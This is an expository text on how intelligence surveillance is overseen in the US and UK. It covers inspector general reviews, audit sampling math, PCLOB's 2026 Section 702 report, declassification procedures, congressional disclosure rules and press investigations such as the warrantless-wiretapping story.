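The FBI's director ordered more than 40 changes after the Page report. Since July 2021, the person swearing to an application has usually been a field agent who knows the case, rather than a headquarters official relying on the agent's word. The National Security Division stopped announcing in advance which applications it would review. It also began checking a sample of applications for important facts the agent had left out. Such omissions don't show up in a Woods file, which contains support only for the statements the agent included.

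One of the reforms, an Office of Internal Auditing at the FBI that the attorney general authorized in 2020, has since weakened. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) found that the office had always been understaffed, with more than a dozen vacancies, and that the FBI was merging it into another division and abolishing its chief's post. Overseers would have missed these problems and counted the reform as a success if they had stopped checking once the office opened.

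### What the reviews did for the people affected

A review can find violations without protecting the people who suffered them. In *Protecting Rights from Within?*, the legal scholar Shirin Sinnar compares five inspector general reviews of national security practices at the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense and at the CIA. She asks whether each review was independent and rigorous, and whether it made the practice public, judged if the practice was lawful and proper, brought relief to victims, led to consequences for senior officials, and limited what the agency could do in future.

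The reviews varied widely, but Sinnar thinks the strongest did very well on publicity and judgment. They identified violations that no court had reviewed, and some criticized conduct where the law was unclear. Inspectors were also good at getting agencies to reform their internal procedures. But even the stronger reviews brought no remedy for most victims, no repercussions for high-level officials and few real limits on the agencies' discretion.

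Fine's review of national security letters exposed the exigent letters and led to better tracking and training, but Congress did not restore the stricter pre-2001 test for issuing a letter. Someone whose phone records the FBI had obtained improperly would probably never learn of it, because the FBI sent its demand to the phone company.

Sinnar's explanation is that inspectors depend on political actors to carry out their reforms. An inspector general can recommend that an agency discipline an official or compensate a victim, but cannot order either. An agency's leaders have good reason to fix a procedure that has embarrassed them, and much less reason to punish one another or invite lawsuits. Inspectors may also avoid constitutional questions, so a practice can pass review because it follows a rule, even if a court might strike that rule down. Sinnar favors strengthening inspectors modestly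 but does not think they can replace courts and legislators.

### What a sample of 60 can show

Suppose an auditor draws 60 searches at random from a surveillance database's log of one million and finds that all 60 were proper. The sample is too small to show that improper searches are very rare.

If 5 percent of the searches were improper, each draw would have a 95 percent chance of turning up a proper one. The chance that all 60 were proper would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 0.046, so a database with 50,000 improper searches would pass this test about one time in 22. At the 95 percent confidence level, the auditor can rule out violation rates above about 4.9 percent but not lower ones, so the number of improper searches could be anywhere from zero to nearly 50,000.

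When a random sample contains no violations, dividing three by the number of records sampled gives an approximate upper limit on the violation rate. A sample of 60 records gives a limit of about 5 percent, 300 gives 1 percent, and 3,000 gives 0.1 percent, which would still allow 1,000 improper searches in a million. The size of the log barely changes the percentage, but the same percentage of a larger log can affect many more people.

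The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation. An auditor who catches only half can rule out only rates above about 10 percent, because half the improper searches would look proper. The calculation also assumes that the sample was random. The inspector general's hand-picked files were enough to prove problems at the FBI, but if they had shown none, they would not have supported any estimate of how common problems were.

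Random samples are bad at finding rare, serious abuses. If officers had used the database 100 times to spy on former partners, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a one in four chance of including any of those searches. An auditor should also pick some records deliberately, such as every search for a journalist or a politician, and report those results separately.

### PCLOB's 2026 report on Section 702

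Section 702 is the US law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This surveillance also collects the messages of Americans who communicate with them. The FBI can search part of the collected data using an American's name, phone number or email address, which officials call a "U.S. person query." In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's search procedures, as the bureau applied them, violated the statute and the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. A 2024 law renewed the program for two years. It required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every U.S. person query beforehand and the Justice Department to audit each one afterwards.

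PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) came out on April 2, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire. The board had lost its quorum, so its staff issued the report without a vote, and Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) questioned its independence. The one remaining member, Beth Williams, also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the law, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. The staff found the program highly valuable and compliance high. These are their main figures.

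| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeting compliance of at least 99.82% at the NSA and 99.96% at the FBI, 2021–2024 | Known breaches of the targeting rules, compared with the number of phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers under surveillance | How serious each breach was; Americans' messages collected within the rules |
| 98.66% of FBI queries about Americans complied, April 2024 to April 2025 | The Justice Department's audit of every query that the FBI identified as being about an American | Queries about Americans that the FBI did not identify |
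| FBI queries about Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025 | Different search terms that the FBI used | Repeated searches for the same term; searches that the FBI did not record |
| 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence, used Section 702 information in 2025 | Articles containing any such information from the NSA | Whether the article needed it |

The targeting figure is calculated by dividing the number of breaches by the number of identifiers and subtracting the result from 100 percent. It doesn't measure the share of surveillance that was proper, because a late notification counts as one breach, and so does wrongly putting someone under surveillance, even if the agency then collects thousands of messages. For scale, PCLOB puts the number of people and groups targeted in 2025 at about 350,000, and 0.18 percent of that is 630. The staff infer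 that the agencies are overwhelmingly not targeting Americans. That is probably right if the government finds most of its own breaches, but the percentage can't show whether it does. The figure also has little bearing on the main dispute, which is about how officials search for Americans in messages that the government collected within the rules.

The fall in queries is harder to dismiss. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* notes that the FBI used to count every search but now leaves out repeats. This makes comparisons with the 3.4 million searches of 2021 misleading, but PCLOB's figures for 2023 and 2025 both use the newer method. The size of the drop also depends on the starting year. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, starts from 2022 and gives 94 percent, while PCLOB starts from 2023 and gives 87 percent. The number rose by 34 percent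 between 2024 and 2025, from 5,518. According to The Record, the FBI's letter to Congress did not include a reason for the rise.

Just Security's stronger objection is that nobody knows the true totals. Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems had included a "participants filter" that let an agent viewing a foreign target's messages pick a person from a list and read that person's exchanges with the target. The FBI did not treat this as a query, so agents did not need approval or a written reason, and the system did not record each use. The Justice Department noticed the filter in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that using it was a query. The FBI switched it off and later restored it with proper records.

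PCLOB concedes that nobody can now count the earlier uses, but its staff think the privacy risk was probably minimal because the filter nearly always showed messages that the agent's original search had already found. This is only partly convincing, because an agent may have a good reason to read a foreign suspect's mail but no good reason to single out one American in it. The query rules exist to make the agent justify the second step. The filter also makes the trend harder to interpret. In 2024, agents who disliked the new paperwork could have used the filter instead of a formal query, and some of the rise in 2025 may be filter searches that the FBI had begun to count. Both effects may be small, but nobody can rule them out without logs.

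The compliance rate of 98.66 percent rests on the Justice Department's own reviews, so PCLOB, the department's inspector general and the surveillance court do not provide three independent confirmations of it. PCLOB took the figure from the inspector general's 2025 review, where the inspector general's office explained that it had not checked individual queries and had relied on the legal judgments of the National Security Division. The high rate the surveillance court saw in 2025 also came from the department's reviews. PCLOB's staff say they used briefings, documents and correspondence, and they mention no test of individual queries.

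Those auditors have a mixed record. The National Security Division found many of the FBI's earlier improper queries and reported them to the court, and it also found the participants filter. But in 2021 the inspector general criticized the division's wiretap reviews as slow and unstrategic. The inspector general had a statutory deadline for the 2025 review and interviewed 26 people, compared with more than 100 for the review of national security letters. Relying on the division was understandable, but it made the 2025 review a much weaker test.

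Defenders of the program take the figures as proof that the 2024 reforms worked. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the report leaves little doubt that the administration carried out the reforms in good faith. PCLOB's staff worry that agents who fear discipline or dislike the paperwork may now avoid proper searches that could reveal a threat. They may be right, but the evidence is anecdotal, and PCLOB acknowledges that neither the department nor the FBI has systematically studied why queries fell.

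Even an accurate count would not satisfy the critics. Just Security argues that the Fourth Amendment requires a judge to approve a search for an American's messages, however few such searches there are. It adds that officials' old objection, that warrants would overwhelm the courts, is much less persuasive if the FBI now makes only a few thousand queries a year. This is a good reply, because anyone who cites the low total as evidence that the reforms worked has to accept that it also makes warrants more practical.

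PCLOB's staff do more than repeat what agencies tell them. They described the participants filter in public, and in a later report they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and clarity. But that finding criticized the FBI's management, and they did not have to test whether agents had broken the rules on searching for Americans to reach it.

An inspector general could easily run such a test by drawing 300 queries at random from those the National Security Division has passed and re-examining each one, as Fine's staff did with the FBI's own audits in 2008. If none turned out to be a violation, then probably fewer than one in a hundred of the queries the division passed were violations. A second random sample, from the queries the FBI did not label as about Americans, would show what share of them actually were.

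## Reporting to the public when the details are secret

When an overseer checks an agency's account, the findings are usually mixed with secrets, such as a target's name or a foreign government's help. Someone has to separate the two before the public can read the findings, and the agency under review usually has a large say in how that is done.

### From secret draft to open report

Reporting to the public is easier if the overseer plans for publication from the start. American classification rules require writers to mark each paragraph with its own level of secrecy, so an editor can extract the unclassified ones. Better still, the overseer can write the findings in unclassified language and put the sensitive evidence in a classified annex. PCLOB did this in its 2023 report on Section 702, which had nearly 300 public pages and several classified annexes, according to the Brennan Center for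 Justice's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), filed in support of the board's dismissed members.

The agency then reads the draft to correct factual mistakes and identify passages that would harm security if published. Neither task entitles it to change the conclusions. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the NSA's phone-records program, it showed the agencies its draft account of the program's effectiveness but not its conclusions. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) states that the classification review did not affect the analysis or recommendations. The White House saw most of the conclusions about three weeks before publication, which gave it time to prepare a response but no veto.

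In 2007, when the board was still part of the president's office, the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned. The editing was one of the reasons Congress made the board independent that year, according to the Brennan Center for Justice brief.

The overseer and the agency then bargain over deletions. The overseer should ask for a reason for each one and offer a substitute, such as a region instead of a country or a range instead of an exact number. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, so the overseer can fairly ask what harm a deletion would prevent. Any remaining deletions should be visible on the page. If the two sides cannot agree, the overseer can appeal to the agency's head and ultimately to the president. If that fails, most American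 overseers can only publish what is left or refuse to publish.

The table shows the main American routes to publication, drawn mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025).

| Route | Who starts it | Who has the last word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of an overseer's draft | The overseer | The agency that classified the information, or the president |
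| Mandatory declassification review | Any citizen, permanent resident or US organization | The agency, or an interagency panel on appeal |
| Freedom of information request | Almost anyone | A court, but properly classified information stays exempt |
| Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president | The board, sometimes at a legislator's request | The president |
| A law ordering a review | Congress | Usually the executive, which carries out the review |
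| A vote to disclose | An intelligence committee | The committee, or its full chamber if the president objects |

Only the last route is designed to let legislators publish something that the president has specifically asked them to keep secret.

### Britain's Russia report

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee must send each report to the prime minister before Parliament sees it. After consulting the committee, the prime minister makes the final decision and can remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The committee must tell readers whether anything has been removed, and it marks deletions with asterisks.

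In March 2019, the committee finished a report on Russian activity against Britain. It agreed with the agencies on what to delete and sent the result to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on October 17. The committee's chair, Dominic Grieve, said that a prime minister normally had ten days to raise objections, while Johnson's office said that such reviews usually took several weeks. Parliament dissolved in early November before the report was published. Johnson won the election on December 12 and cleared the report the next day, but the committee had ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved, and the government took until July 2020 to set up a new one. The new members published the report on July 21, six days after electing Julian Lewis as chair against the government's wishes.

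In the report, the committee mainly criticized the government for not trying to find out whether Russia had swung the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The report did not show that Russia had done so. When the committee asked MI5, the domestic intelligence service, what it knew, the first answer was six lines long. The committee wanted the agencies to assess the question and publish a summary, but the government refused on the day the report came out.

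Eight weeks is not unusually long for clearing a sensitive report, but it is hard to believe that the review finished the day after the election by chance. Johnson could keep the whole report from voters by doing nothing, without having to delete the awkward passages. A deadline would fix this. If the prime minister has not specified any deletions within, say, thirty days, the committee should be free to publish. A finished report also should not have to wait for a new committee after an election.

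### What senators knew about the phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. From May 2006, the surveillance court allowed the NSA to use Section 215 to collect nearly all the call records of certain phone companies every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The NSA kept them for five years.

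An analyst began with a "seed," a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the third step alone would reach a million numbers.

The intelligence committees knew about the program. In 2009 and 2011 the administration gave them short classified papers about it for other legislators to read before voting to extend Section 215. The House committee did not share the 2011 paper with the rest of the House, though it offered briefings. Members who learned about the program still could not explain it to voters.

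Two Democrats on the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, tried to warn the public without revealing the secret. In May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. The next year, the two senators wrote to the attorney general about the gap between what most people thought Section 215 allowed and what the government claimed it allowed. Attentive readers could work out that the government had a secret interpretation of the law, but not that this interpretation covered their own phone calls.

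The committee's leaders saw less need to inform the public. In December 2012 the Senate rejected proposals to disclose more about surveillance under a related law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Oversight Steps Back from Public Accountability* quotes the chair, Dianne Feinstein, as saying "We are the public," and her Republican deputy, Saxby Chambliss, as calling the committees "the eyes and ears of the American people." Both were describing proxy publicity without reports to the public. The committee held one public hearing that year, its fewest in at least a quarter of a century, although a congressional official explained that most recent public hearings had been for nominees and that there were no nominees in 2012.

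On March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false. His staff had sent Clapper the question a day earlier, and after the hearing they gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer, but it did not. Wyden could not correct it in public because the truth was classified. After the program became public, Clapper first called his answer the "least untruthful" one available and later said he had not thought of Section 215.

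The public learned of the program on June 5, 2013, when *The Guardian* published a document from Edward Snowden. Even so, that month the Senate committee stopped its former general counsel, Vicki Divoll, from explaining on the record how it oversaw the agencies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* describes. A spokesman said the information was "committee sensitive."

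### What PCLOB found once it could publish

A week after the leak, thirteen senators from both parties asked PCLOB for an unclassified report. The board had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman had taken office only a week before the leak. The board interviewed officials, read classified court opinions and held two public meetings. In January 2014 it published its conclusions, including a finding, by a 3–2 vote, that the program was unlawful.

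The majority gave four reasons. The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the government collected them. They could not all be "relevant" unless the word had no limits. The orders made companies hand over new records every day, while the statute covered records they already had. The statute also allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain the records.

The government also argued that Congress had approved the program by extending Section 215 twice while the program was running. PCLOB replied that accepting this argument would weaken the public's ability to know what the law is and hold legislators accountable for it. Thompson's argument about consent supports the board's position.

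The board found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years it had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The program mostly gave investigators more leads on suspects they already knew, largely duplicating the FBI's own work, or reassured them that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board recognized that such reassurance saves time in an emergency but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records. It saw no evidence of bad faith by the officials involved.

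PCLOB's report influenced Congress. The Brennan Center for Justice brief notes that senators relied on it for information about the program's scope, legality and value in the debates that led Congress to end bulk collection in 2015. A court ruling against the program that May and the pressure that followed Snowden's disclosures must also have contributed to that decision.

Wyden and Udall had some influence before the leak. They later said that in 2011 they had pressed officials for evidence that a similar program for email records worked, and that the NSA shut it down that year after failing to produce any. Overseers can sometimes change what an agency does without speaking publicly. But most of the committee disagreed with the two senators about the phone records, and the senators could not tell voters what the committee knew or ask for their support.

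A later case shows how much publication can add. The CIA had withheld the full extent of a bulk collection program even from the Senate committee, which learned about it from PCLOB's classified work on the agency. Wyden and another senator asked in April 2021 for that work to be released, and the CIA published redacted documents ten months later. The documents included a recommendation by PCLOB's staff that CIA analysts write down their reasons for searching for Americans' information. Once the recommendation was public, Wyden could ask the agency's director at an open hearing to adopt it. The director promised to do so within six months, and a year later he testified that the agency had adopted it.

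### Releasing secrets over a president's objection

The Senate committee had a lawful way to reveal the phone-records program. Its 1976 founding resolution lets it publish classified information if a majority of its members think doing so would serve the public interest. Common Dreams' *Senate Committee Had Authority to Expose NSA All Along* (2013) drew attention to the rule after Snowden's disclosures.

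Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), a legal blog post, explains how the committee can release information that the executive wants kept secret. The committee votes, consults the Senate's two party leaders and notifies the president. It may publish after five days unless the president objects personally and in writing, certifying that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest. If the president objects, the committee or the two leaders jointly can refer the dispute to the full Senate. The Senate debates it in closed session and votes in public, without revealing the secret, within nine days of the referral.

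The House has a similar rule. If the president objects, the committee can drop the matter or refer it to the full House. If the chair then does nothing for four days when the House is in session, any member may bring the matter up for a secret debate of up to two hours (Reynolds, 2018, *The Little-Known Rule that Allowed Congress to Release Devin Nunes's Memo*).

Neither chamber used these powers for about forty years. The Senate committee did not invoke its rule even during its long dispute with the CIA over the interrogation report. Reynolds quotes a congressional oversight expert who thinks the rule can still be useful as a threat, because it forces a president to take personal responsibility for the secrecy. That is plausible, but a threat probably loses much of its force when nobody carries it out for four decades.

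The rules also don't help a minority on the committee. Wyden could have called for a vote on the phone records, but the majority supported both the program and its secrecy. Members who publish on their own risk punishment by their chamber. A document in the CIA's online reading room lists the Senate's penalties, which include censure, removal from the committee and expulsion. House members must swear not to disclose classified information without the House's authorization, while senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

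The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put most of the rest into its record. Wyden could probably have described the phone-records program on the Senate floor without going to prison, but he might have lost his committee seat and with it his access to other secret information.

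The first use of the House rule was partisan. In January 2018 the intelligence committee's Republicans voted to release a memo by their chairman, Devin Nunes, which accused the FBI of misleading the surveillance court about Carter Page. They voted against releasing the Democrats' reply alongside it, according to WSVN's *House Intel Committee Votes to Release Nunes Memo on FBI*. The Justice Department and the FBI director had asked Nunes to hold it back, but President Trump cleared the memo. The committee later voted to release the reply, but Trump objected until Democrats accepted deletions, so the public could read the Republican memo three weeks before the reply.

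The inspector general later found serious errors in the Page applications, so the subject deserved exposure. But readers in February 2018 had two short partisan memos and almost none of the evidence behind them.

Because Trump cleared the memo himself, the episode also left open whether Congress can publish classified information without the president's permission. The White House's reply to Nunes, published in the Daily Herald's *Read full text of Republican memo on surveillance abuses*, invoked the president's constitutional authority. But Point of Order's *Does the Obama Administration Challenge the Senate’s Authority to Release Classified Information* (2014) notes that no senator in the 1976 debate questioned the Senate's power to publish without executive permission.

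### The transcripts of March 2026

On March 24, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee voted to release transcripts of two closed 2019 hearings at which Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, testified about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. The committee sent the classified transcript to the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, for review (House Intelligence Committee, 2026), and its vote was not one to override the president.

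Gabbard's office returned the cleared transcripts on April 10, seventeen days after the vote. The office had taken nearly eight months to let a complaint about Gabbard herself go to Congress. Old transcripts are probably easier to clear than a complaint about very sensitive intelligence, but the contrast suggests that officials can work quickly when publication suits them.

Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, said that releasing the transcripts would let Americans make "their own determinations," according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson* (2026). In a press release the same day, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), Gabbard's office (ODNI) accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand accounts and failing to carry out a complete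 investigation.

The second charge misstates his job. Fox News' *Gabbard claims coordinated effort* points out that the law required Atkinson only to decide whether the complaint "appears credible," not to prove it. In the testimony Gabbard's office quotes against him, he acknowledges that he had not established whether the alleged acts took place. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, predicted that the administration's response, which apparently included a criminal referral, would "chill future whistleblowers" (Himes 2026).

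Publishing full transcripts is much better than publishing a memo about them, because readers can check Gabbard's claims against the testimony. The partisan advantage comes from choosing which old secrets to release. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ inquiry into John Brennan intensifies after House sends classified transcripts* (2026), Republicans at the same meeting voted along party lines to send prosecutors other transcripts connected with John Brennan, the former CIA director. Democrats objected that they had received the material only days earlier. They will control the committee from January 2027 and will then be able to choose which secrets to release.

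A committee could limit this advantage by publishing whole documents, giving both parties time to read them, and releasing the minority's comments on the same day. It could also let a third of its members send a document for declassification review without the chair's consent. A single committee member can already ask the Public Interest Declassification Board to consider particular records, but the board only advises the president.

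### What an open report can nearly always state

An overseer that cannot publish its evidence can still publish a good deal about its findings. Almost every public report should include these six items.

| Item | What to publish | What can usually stay secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | The law or order, and how the agency interprets it | The facts of particular operations |
| Counts | How often the agency used the power, and on roughly how many people | Names, places and cooperating companies |
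| Error rates | How many records the overseer checked, how it chose them and how many broke the rules | Details that identify a case |
| Refusals | The kind of record withheld, for how long and the reason given | The name of the database or compartment |
| Dissents | Who disagreed, and with which conclusion | Secret evidence for either side |
| Recommendations | Each one, and whether the agency carried it out | Technical details of the remedy |

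Most of this was available for the phone-records program long before Snowden. The Senate committee could have published the government's reading of Section 215 and reported that two committee members objected to it. It could also have reported that the NSA used fewer than 300 seed numbers in 2012, and that the government told the court in 2009 that about 15,900 of the 17,835 numbers on an NSA alert list did not meet the required standard of suspicion. None of these disclosures would have named a suspect or a phone company.

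Later public reports on Section 215 included much of this. PCLOB printed separate statements by Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, the two members who disagreed with the board's conclusion that the program was unlawful. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported publicly on whether the FBI had followed the recommendations in the office's March 2008 review, and found that the attorney general did not adopt new privacy procedures until March 2013. The office's next review described the types of records the FBI requested, the subjects of the orders and how long the process took (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2016)).

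### The risk of helping an adversary

Intelligence officials worry that adversaries can combine harmless facts into a useful picture. A very small count may reveal a great deal. If an agency reports using a power once in a year against one foreign embassy's staff, that embassy will know whom the agency means. To avoid this, the overseer can publish a range, combine several years' counts or delay the figure.

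The legal basis is harder to disguise, because it can reveal a capability. If the government had explained in 2011 that it collected nearly everyone's call records, some terrorists might have stopped using phones. But anyone planning an attack already had reason to assume that investigators could get phone records, and the program had achieved little. PCLOB thought that the purpose and framework of domestic collection should always be open to public debate. It also noted that the government had described some unleaked programs, such as the National Counterterrorism Center's handling of personal data, without damaging security.

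After Section 215 surveillance was exposed in 2013, the FBI used the power much less, partly because companies resisted the orders and the process took a long time, according to The Intercept's *FBI Says Edward Snowden Is Reason Companies Are Resisting* (2016). That is a loss if some of the requests were useful. But the companies were reacting to the stigma of a program that the government had hidden, so the episode supports explaining a power early at least as much as it supports keeping it secret.

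Since 2014 the intelligence agencies have published annual figures on their surveillance, including the number of foreigners they target under Section 702. They would hardly have kept publishing for more than a decade if they thought such totals revealed much, though outsiders can't rule out hidden damage. An agency that wants to withhold a particular figure should therefore have to explain to the overseer, in writing, what specific harm publishing it would cause, and the public report should include a notice that a figure is missing.

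## How the press checks secret government without a clearance

Journalists have no right to see government secrets, but if they obtain one, they can publish it without asking the executive. Committees and inspectors general usually need the executive's agreement first.

The best-known description of the press as an overseer comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richmond Newspapers, Inc. v. Virginia* (1980). A Virginia judge had closed a murder trial, forcing two reporters to leave the courtroom. The Court ruled 7–1 that criminal trials must normally be open. Chief Justice Warren Burger remarked that people now learn about trials mainly from the media, and that this supports journalists' claim to be "surrogates for the public." The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Richmond Newspapers, Inc. v. Virginia (1980)* describes the case as the first in which the Court found that the public had some constitutional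 right of access to government information.

The right to attend trials does not extend to government secrets. Burger's opinion, available on FindLaw, tied it to "places traditionally open to the public." Reporters could attend the trial because it was open to everyone, but they cannot demand to read the NSA's files, which have never been public. Burger had already written, in a 1978 case about a county jail, that the Constitution gives the press no right to information the government controls.

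Journalists cannot compel officials to answer either, but prosecutors can question reporters under oath. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not let reporters refuse to tell a grand jury about their sources. The Court has not reversed *Branzburg*, but James Goodale, the *New York Times*'s chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, suggested in an article on his website that *Richmond Newspapers* might lead it to do so, since reporters can't gather information if they can't protect their sources.

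American journalists have strong protection against court orders that would stop them from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers. It left open whether the government could prosecute a newspaper afterwards, and no US prosecutor has yet won a conviction against a news organization for publishing classified information.

### From a tip to a story

The *Times*'s investigation of warrantless wiretapping shows how reporters work within these limits. In October 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept, without warrants, calls and emails between the United States and other countries if it suspected one party of terrorist links. A 1978 law generally required the surveillance court to approve such intercepts.

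The administration briefed only a few congressional leaders on the program. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, objected in a 2003 letter that he could not evaluate it alone. He added that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for terrorists, which Congress was about to shut down. The letter was also secret, so the public learned nothing from it.

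In the spring of 2004, Thomas Tamm, a lawyer at the Justice Department, called the *Times* reporter Eric Lichtblau from a pay phone in a subway station. Tamm had noticed that some wiretap applications went through an unusual channel hidden from most of his colleagues, but he knew few details. Lichtblau's colleague James Risen was hearing about the program from other people.

Because a single source may have a grudge or know only part of the story, reporters look for others who learned the facts independently, and for documents, such as the leaked emails that revealed immigration agents' face-recognition app in 2025. Nearly a dozen current and former officials talked to *Times* reporters on condition of anonymity before the paper published the wiretapping story. Readers could not judge those officials' motives and had to trust the editors, a weakness of leaks that Sagar emphasizes.

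Reporters next ask the government for comment. This gives officials a chance to correct mistakes, and their reaction can be evidence. Risen later wrote that he got the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, on the phone in October 2004 and read him the top of the draft. Hayden gasped, then said that whatever the NSA was doing was legal, which Risen took as confirmation.

The request for comment also gives the government a chance to argue against publication. Senior officials met the *Times* editors and told them that the story would alert terrorists to the surveillance and that the program had legal safeguards that satisfied everyone involved. The paper held the story before the November 2004 election and decided again that December not to publish it.

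The assurance about the law was false. In March 2004, the Justice Department's leaders had refused to certify part of the program as lawful, and several of them and the FBI's director had been ready to resign until Bush agreed to change it. An inspector general could have asked for the department's legal opinions, but the editors had only the officials' word and what their reporters could find, and at that point they accepted the officials' word.

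Risen then put the story in a book, *State of War*, due out in January 2006, so the editors had to reconsider. Bill Keller, the executive editor, has said that further reporting also persuaded him that doubts inside the government were more serious than he had understood. In early December 2005, Bush called Keller and the paper's publisher to the Oval Office and asked them not to print the story. The paper published it on December 16.

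The article left out some technical details that officials thought would help terrorists. It told readers that the paper had waited a year to publish, but the delay was longer. In 2006 Byron Calame, the paper's public editor, established that the *Times* had a draft before the 2004 election. Voters therefore chose between Bush and John Kerry without knowing about the program.

The editors' caution was understandable three years after September 11. People might die if the editors misjudged the danger, and they had no good way to estimate it. But in 2005 they met the security concern by omitting details, and the same omissions would probably have worked in 2004. Editors facing such a request should ask officials which facts would cause harm and how, and should check any claim that a program is legal.

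### Why some stories lead to inquiries

Bush confirmed the program the day after the story appeared and called the disclosure shameful. Rockefeller released his letter that week. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that a senator has considerable power over the executive branch and should not pretend to be helpless. This was partly fair, because Rockefeller could have pressed for a committee vote, but Roberts led the majority that would have defeated him. In March 2006, the committee's Republicans voted down a full investigation and instead created a small subcommittee to monitor the program.

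A federal judge found the program unconstitutional in August 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which made much of the surveillance legal, and ordered five inspectors general to review the earlier surveillance. The story had led to an official review, but the public report did not come out until July 2009, three and a half years after the story. Most of the intelligence officials the inspectors general interviewed had trouble naming a specific case in which the program had contributed to a counterterrorism success.

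Seymour Hersh got a much faster response when he reported in the *Times* on December 22, 1974, that the CIA had run a huge illegal operation against the antiwar movement and kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. Hersh had learned of an internal list of the agency's misdeeds, which insiders called the "family jewels." Two days before publication, he put his findings to William Colby, the CIA's director. Colby tried to correct what he saw as exaggerations, and in doing so confirmed the main points.

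President Ford appointed a commission within two weeks of Hersh's story, and both chambers of Congress set up their own investigations within two months, including the Church inquiry. Some journalists had thought the story overblown. Ford's commission found that the CIA's main domestic program had files on about 7,200 Americans, fewer than Hersh had reported, but also an index naming more than 300,000 people and organizations.

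Political circumstances explain the different responses better than the quality of the reporting does, since the 2005 story was at least as well sourced. In 1974, Nixon had just resigned over Watergate, voters had elected a heavily Democratic Congress, and the CIA's director did not deny the main claims. In 2005, the president defended the program and his party controlled both chambers. A newspaper can publish a secret, but getting the remaining records takes someone with subpoena power, who may choose not to use it.

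### Indexing: why coverage follows official disagreement

Politics may also affect what journalists report. In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that mainstream journalists "index" the range of views in their coverage to the range among powerful officials. Reporters quote critics and investigate a policy's weaknesses when leading politicians disagree about it, but criticism largely disappears from the news when those politicians agree or keep quiet, even if many citizens object.

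News coverage can follow the range of debate among officials even when journalists are neither timid nor biased. Officials hold regular briefings, their statements are news because they have power, and a reporter who quotes both parties seems fair. Bennett tested the idea on nearly four years of *Times* coverage of US aid to rebels in Nicaragua. When opposition in Congress faded in 1986, critical opinions in the newspaper declined too.

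Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino (2010) examined all 1,434 stories about Iraq on the three main American networks' evening news in the eight months before the 2003 invasion. The networks quoted Bush administration officials more than anyone else and rarely quoted antiwar groups or Democrats who opposed the war. The theory predicts this, because most leading Democrats were not openly opposing the invasion.

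In May 2004 the *Times* published a note to readers about mistakes in its coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons. Its editors had reviewed hundreds of articles and found some less rigorous than they should have been. The paper had relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had given alarming claims prominent space and sometimes buried later articles that cast doubt on them.

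The note also identified a failure of corroboration. American officials often confirmed what the exiles told reporters, but the same exiles had also been talking to the officials. Two sources who rely on the same person count as only one. Reporters can guard against this by asking each source how they know, and readers of stories based on anonymous officials can usefully ask the same question.

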